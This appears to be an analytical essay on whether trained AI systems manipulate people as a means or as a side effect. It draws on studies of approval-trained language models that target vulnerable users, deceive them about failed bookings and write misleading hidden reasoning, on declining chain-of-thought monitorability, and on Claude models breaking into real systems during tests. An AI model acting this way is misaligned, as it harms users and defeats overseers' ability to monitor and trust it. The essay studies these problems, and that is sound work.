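Training can also turn a means into an end. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it also chased the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

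The return assistant could similarly learn to make users anxious as an end in itself. If anxious users later stopped coming back, their anxiety would no longer contribute to the training reward, but the assistant would keep making users anxious.

### Selection without an aim

Training can favour an influence on people even if the system never reasons about that influence. Suppose a developer keeps the conversations after which users came back, trains the assistant to imitate them, and repeats the process. At first, of every 100 users, 50 get the vivid reply and 25 of them return, while 50 get the plain reply and 10 return. The vivid reply therefore accounts for 25 of the 35 conversations the developer keeps, or 71%.

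The next table shows how often the assistant would send the vivid reply after each round. The last column assumes that the developer instead keeps the conversations in which users recalled the advice.

| Rounds of training | Developer keeps return visits | Developer keeps recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 71% | 57% |
| 2 | 86% | 64% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% |

When the developer keeps return visits as the training reward, anxiety causes the whole increase in the vivid reply's share. If the vivid reply frightened no more people than the plain one, its share would stay at 50%. Anxiety is therefore a means relative to the training reward. But the assistant may have learned only a habit of writing vividly, in which case it would not intend the anxiety.

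Influence can also become useful when training counts rewards further ahead. In the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, the first conspiracy theory Bob sees earns a reward of −100, and each later one earns 100 because his preferences have changed. If training adds up rewards over more than two steps, the best policy always influences him. A developer might choose the longer period for technical reasons, without considering Bob's beliefs.

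Some influence may not come from a reward. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet, including novels, so an auditor has to look at the training data as well as the objective. Companies also retrain and adjust their systems repeatedly. If a company keeps the versions of a recommender that earn the most money, this selection could favour manipulation that raises revenue over months, even though each version's training rewards only short-term results.

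### Side effects that rise with the reward

The last column of the table, by contrast, shows a side effect of selecting for memorable replies. After three rounds, 41 users in 100 are anxious, up from 35 at the start, even though anxiety does not help anyone remember the advice.

This influence is an incentivised side effect, which Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives do not remove. It arises here because the more memorable reply is also more frightening.

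Side effects of this kind can be large and systematic. Suppose the plain reply becomes the vivid one in ten steps, and each step makes 2 more users in every 100 recall the advice and 3 more anxious. The recall assistant will choose the tenth step, and so would an assistant designed to frighten people. If the developer added an eleventh step with the same effects, both would choose that. Better optimisation would therefore increase the side effect as long as fear and recall rose together.

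### Language models trained for approval

The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that selection of this kind can produce very specific behaviour. In each round, other language models played users and gave the model's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the others less likely. The researchers used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings: therapy-style conversations, help with bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already been through safety training.

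In the therapy setting, 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and the model identified them from cues in their background descriptions. The cues implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. When the researchers gave the model two openings that differed only in the user's traits, it encouraged the dependent user but not the independent one. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, a model trained with this 2% scored about the same as before.

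The targeting shows that the model had learned which users would reward encouragement, rather than simply becoming more agreeable to everyone. But a habit of encouraging people described as dependent would produce the same replies, whether or not the model represented why those people approved. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the training reward favoured than of what the model was trying to do.

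Even relative to the training reward, whether an effect is a means or a side effect depends on the setting. Users in the booking task disliked hearing that a booking had failed, so their false belief that it had succeeded was a means of winning approval. In the advice task, the harmful action was also a means, because it tended to raise users' later ratings. But each therapy conversation was a single exchange that the user rated immediately, so nothing a real user did afterwards could have affected the rating. If the model's encouragement led someone to relapse into drug use, the relapse would be a side effect, and a definition limited to means would cover the user's approval but not the relapse.

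The study used only simulated users, whose feedback the researchers designed to be exploitable. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because targeting can develop even when only a small minority of users give exploitable feedback. They also found similar harmful behaviour in another model family, Google's Gemma 2. They tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to show whether longer conversations would lead to more manipulation.

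### When a route is blocked

The best argument for keeping the distinction is that it helps predict what a system will do after someone fixes a problem. If a system uses an influence as a means, blocking one route to it should lead the system to look for another. If the influence is a side effect, it should not recur once the system has a harmless way to reach its objective.

Suppose a health company bans the vivid reply, so the options are now the plain reply and two new ones. One gives the advice in rhyme, and the other hints that the user might have a rarer and more serious illness. Only anxious users return, as before.

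| Reply | Users who recall the advice | Users who are anxious and return | Recall assistant's reward | Return assistant's reward | Mixed assistant's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Rhyme | 75% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Hint | 60% | 45% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

When the vivid reply is banned, the recall assistant switches to the rhyme, and anxiety falls to the level of the plain reply. The return assistant switches to the hint, and 45 users in 100 are still anxious. The ban is enough for the first company, but the second would have to either change the reward or ban the hint and then whatever the assistant chose next. The companies need different remedies, even though an effect-based experiment with the vivid reply would have given both the same results.

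Carroll and colleagues suggest using adaptation as evidence of intent. They say that if a system changes its behaviour in ways that maintain or increase its influence on someone, its behaviour would seem to result from planning. The behavioural definition of intention is also based on how a system's behaviour changes, but the change it concerns is the response to an outcome being guaranteed rather than obstructed.

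The booking task provides some evidence of adaptation. When the researchers filtered conversations with problematic replies out of the training data, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from booking instead. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) describes a conversation in which a user wanted tickets for an international film festival and the model replied that watching subtitles for several films could be tiring. Carroll compares such fixes to "whack a mole", because manipulation reappears in subtler forms as long as the incentive remains.

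However, the model developed this new behaviour while the researchers were training it with the filter in place. They did not show that a finished model would look for another route if someone blocked its first one mid-conversation. The result is therefore good evidence that the training reward favoured influence as a means, but weaker evidence that the model had learned to seek influence.

The test can also give the wrong answer. If the only good alternative to the vivid reply were an alarming photograph that 78% of users would remember, the recall assistant would choose it and anxiety would rise again. The return assistant might stop frightening people if it could bring them back by promising the rest of the answer tomorrow. Users would still return, but anxiety would no longer be the means. The mixed assistant switches to the rhyme, so it looks like the recall assistant even though anxiety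 had been adding to its reward. A tester would need to offer several alternatives and know roughly how well each one worked.

### Scale, foresight and responsibility

The distinction is less convincing as a measure of how much a system's influence matters. If the recall assistant has ten times as many users as the return assistant, its side effect harms ten times as many people as the influence the return assistant uses as a means. A regulator who looked only for influence used as a means would start with the return assistant, even though it harms fewer people.

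Quinn judges harmful means more strictly because an agent who uses them presumes that the victims are available for its purposes. This reason is also hard to apply to trained systems. An assistant's habit of vivid writing might survive training only because it frightened users, yet the assistant may presume nothing about them.

The idea of foresight may not fit trained systems either. A foreseen side effect has to appear in the system's own model, but Carroll and colleagues warn that AI systems may use different concepts from people. A system might have no separate representation of a person's beliefs or preferences, and its planning might not look like planning to influence a mind, even if it had that effect. An auditor who searched the assistant for a representation of anxiety could find none and conclude that the anxiety was an accident, even though the assistant had represented much the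 same thing in another form.

Developers, by contrast, can find out about these effects. The health company could run a trial with 2,000 people to learn how many users the vivid reply frightens. If it then launched the assistant, the launch would be a human decision with a foreseen harm, and double effect could apply to it directly. Carroll and colleagues say that talking about an AI system's intent doesn't relieve designers of responsibility for making it safe.

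The company's purpose may also differ from the assistant's training reward. Suppose the company earns money from visits and keeps the recall assistant because it makes users anxious and anxious users return. Their anxiety is a side effect relative to the training reward but a means for the company to make money. An audit of the assistant alone would miss this.

A case that did not involve manipulating people shows how serious disregard for side effects can be. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly,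 but it found no attempt at concealment. Harming real organisations does not seem to have helped the models complete their tasks, so the harm was probably a side effect. Anthropic still considered the behaviour misaligned.

These objections count against excusing a side effect on the grounds that the system gained nothing from it. The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy, because a company needs to know whether its assistant will use a harmless alternative.

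### Reading aims from reasoning and internals

If auditors could see what a system was aiming at, they would not have to infer it from behaviour. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They caution that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and may not remain possible.

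If one of the health assistants wrote "this may frighten the user" in its reasoning, that would suggest it foresaw the anxiety, while "frightened users come back" would suggest it was using the anxiety to bring users back. If the reasoning did not mention anxiety, the auditor would learn little, because a model does not necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead. Williams and colleagues gave one of their therapy models a hidden scratchpad and compared its reasoning about the same user with different character traits. When the model encouraged harmful behaviour, it almost always claimed to be acting for the user's well-being, sometimes while planning to deceive the user. It rarely stated openly harmful motives. Training on user feedback had distorted the model's reasoning, even though the researchers had not used written reasoning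 during training. They say that such reasoning would look like evidence of intent to manipulate if it reflected how the model reached its answers, but they do not assume that it did.

More recent work suggests that written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some properties that make systems monitorable are weakening faster than they expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that building more intelligent models is likely to make them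 harder to monitor, based on two measures it calls imperfect. AISI adds that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

One alternative is to examine a model's internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's researchers have shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to work with nearer-term uses in safety. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. According to Lindsey, investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text in some of its monitors, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

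Even an accurate translation might not distinguish a means from a side effect. It could show that the assistant had represented the user's anxiety without showing whether that representation made the vivid reply more likely. Finding out would still require a cut test on the model's internal activity.

The CoinRun agents illustrate the difficulty on a small scale. Each has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to positions near the end of the level, with the highest beside the end wall, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the wall permeable. If the critic's values had reflected the agent's goal, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went through to the other side in all 114 cases in which it reached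 the wall.
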